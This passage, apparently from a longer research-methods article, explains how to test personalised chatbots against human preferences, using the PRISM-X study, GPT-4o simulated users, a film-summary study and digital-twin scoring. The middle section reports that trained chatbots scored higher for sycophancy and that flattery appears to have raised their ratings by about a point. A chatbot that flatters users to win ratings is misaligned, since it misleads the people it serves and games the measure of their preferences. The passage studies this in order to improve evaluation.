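Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users. They prompted GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to play each participant, based on that person's background and written statements about their values and how AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the other, it had its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them.

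The simulated user's estimates of the four chatbots' overall popularity correlated with the human estimates at 0.99 in the first version and 0.98 in the second, though the first version ranked the pooled chatbot slightly above the personalised one. But the simulated user named the individual person's favourite only 40.1% of the time after reading the real conversations and 32.3% after holding its own. People's own rankings and ratings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

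People ranked the personalised chatbot first about a third of the time, so a simulator that always picked it would have done about as well as the one that held whole conversations. Simulators did better when they were given the real conversations, but they still lacked most of the information about individual tastes.

The simulated user's bias towards the chatbot listed first helps explain how poor individual guesses produced good averages. After holding its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. Because the researchers shuffled the order each time, every chatbot benefited equally often, and the bias largely cancelled out in the averages even though it spoiled many individual rankings. If the personalised chatbot had always come first, the simulation would have greatly exaggerated its popularity.

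The simulated conversations also differed from the real ones. Real users brought up abortion, immigration and recent news, while simulated users favoured general debates on subjects such as remote work. On a ten-point scale of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), real users' messages averaged 1.18 and simulated users' 3.41. The chatbots in turn gave simulated users more specific and more opinionated answers, so the simulated judgments were partly based on behaviour that real users would not have seen. Newer simulators may do better, but developers would need to test how well they match individuals as well as averages.

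### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When two targets disagree, a tester should rule out ordinary causes before concluding that people want conflicting things. Five checks, starting with the easiest, cover most of these causes.

In PRISM-X, ratings matched payments about as often as they matched rankings, so no difference between the two needs a special explanation. For the simulated users, the 68.8% is a useful benchmark but not an exact ceiling. If people's two answers were independent, the best possible method could name the favourite between 68.8% and about 82% of the time. People gave both answers in one sitting, so the true limit could be lower, but it would have to be much lower to explain the simulated users' 32.3%.

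The behavioural measures need a separate check, such as whether the same chatbot attracts the most messages in two conversations on similar subjects. For the film study, a tester could repeat a few of the 20 pairs. The ceiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation in that study, because people who chose a level for each inference gained 2.6 points of accuracy at tuned settings.

Both targets should also describe the same level, either individuals or groups. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) evaluates the two levels separately in 19 studies of "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. To score a twin, the researchers divide the average gap between its answers and the person's by the length of the scale, then subtract the result from 1. For groups, they compare the distribution of the twins' answers with that of the people's answers.

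The two scores can differ completely. Suppose half of a group answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 5, and every twin gives the opposite of its person's answer. The distributions match perfectly, but the individual score is 0. A twin that always answered 3 would score 0.5, so the individual score also needs a baseline.

This check resolves most of the apparent conflict over the simulated users, who were good at ranking chatbots but poor at identifying a person's favourite. In the film study, the mismatch is between a person's general taste and what they want to watch tonight. A tester could ask half the participants which film they would rather watch now and the other half which is more their kind of film. If the corrections improved predictions only for the second question, the summary was right about general taste, which the original test didn't measure.

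Agreement needs checking too, because two targets can share a bias. In PRISM-X, that bias is probably towards longer answers. The trained chatbots' opening answers averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the generic chatbot and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the prompted chatbot was no less popular than the generic one in opening choices or rankings. The personalised and pooled chatbots still had an advantage over the generic one in the rankings, both with odds of 1.19.

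Kirk and colleagues take the advantage that the personalised chatbot keeps after adjusting for length as a sign that individual training does more than produce longer text. But the pooled chatbot had identical odds without any individual training, which is evidence against this. Adjusting for length can also remove some of the real advantage, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user wanted, and people have longer conversations with a chatbot they enjoy.

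Flattery is another possible shared bias. The trained chatbots scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, and each additional point of sycophancy was associated with ratings about 2.25 points higher, even after adjusting for length. If that link is causal, flattery contributed about one rating point to their lead. Specific, tailored content probably contributed about two, so most of the lead is not necessarily a concern.

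In the film study, correcting the model influenced both results. The same people judged the summaries and the predictions just after making their corrections, so the results don't confirm each other independently. A tester could add a third summary that repeats the inferences a person affirmed and ignores her choices. If people liked it as much as the corrected model's summary, recognizing the inferences they had affirmed would be enough to explain their preference for the corrected model's summary.

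Testing the same method in another setting shows whether the disagreement comes from the method or from the test conditions. *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which analyses seven collections of human comparisons, found that Reddit users favour jokes and informality while PRISM participants mark them down. A reward model trained on one group's choices could fail with the other group even if both had answered consistently.

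Wojtowicz and colleagues tested two settings and found that affirming or removing inferences helped with dilemmas but not with films, so neither study alone supports a general claim about such corrections. In PRISM-X, the trained chatbots' lead held for emotional wellbeing, a subject absent from the original dataset. But people had to use all four chatbots at once in every setting. Letting them use whichever they liked for a week would be a much better test of whether their behaviour agrees with their ratings.

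The last check is to ask again later, once people have forgotten their first answers or lived with the results. PRISM-X provides some evidence of this kind. The researchers showed participants the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92.0% agreed that it still represented their preferences. When then invited to edit it, 46.8% did. Most edits were small, but asking only for agreement would have missed them.

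People judged the new conversations on the spot, so the two-year gap does not show whether they would still approve of the chatbots' answers later. Researchers could show them the same conversations after a month and ask which advice they had used. For the film study, a week might be enough. If people who no longer remember their corrections still prefer the corrected summary, recognition is a much less likely explanation.

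### What a report of the test should state

A report should give the exact question people answered, because "Which would you rather watch right now?" and "Which summary is better?" test different claims. It should also say who answered, how long after the event they answered, what they had seen or done beforehand, and whether several measures came from the same people in the same session.

Every score needs a baseline and, where possible, a ceiling. For a choice between four chatbots, the baselines are chance and the result of always naming the most popular one, and the ceiling is how consistently people name the same favourite. The baseline should match the claim. Beating a generic chatbot is evidence that training helped, but evidence for personalisation requires a comparison with a pooled model trained on the same data.

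Researchers should use the same version of the method for every measure, or publish the results for each version side by side, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do in an appendix. They should also state what information the method had. In an experiment where people correct inferences after each choice, the correction reveals something about the choice, so a held-out test must withhold both the choice and the correction from the method.

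The handling of failures and exclusions can matter more than the effect itself. In PRISM-X, the lead ranges from 0.4 to 4.0 points depending on how they are handled, so a report needs to give results under the main alternatives. Testers should also fix their list of measures in advance and report every one, including those that turn out badly, because with five measures and a small effect, there is a good chance that at least one will look significant.

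The headline should then be no stronger than the measure supports. For the film corrections, a fair version would be that minutes after making corrections, 151 people preferred a summary that included them, but that the corrections did not detectably improve predictions of what those people would choose to watch. It would also include the caveat that nobody measured how often the same people repeat their choices.
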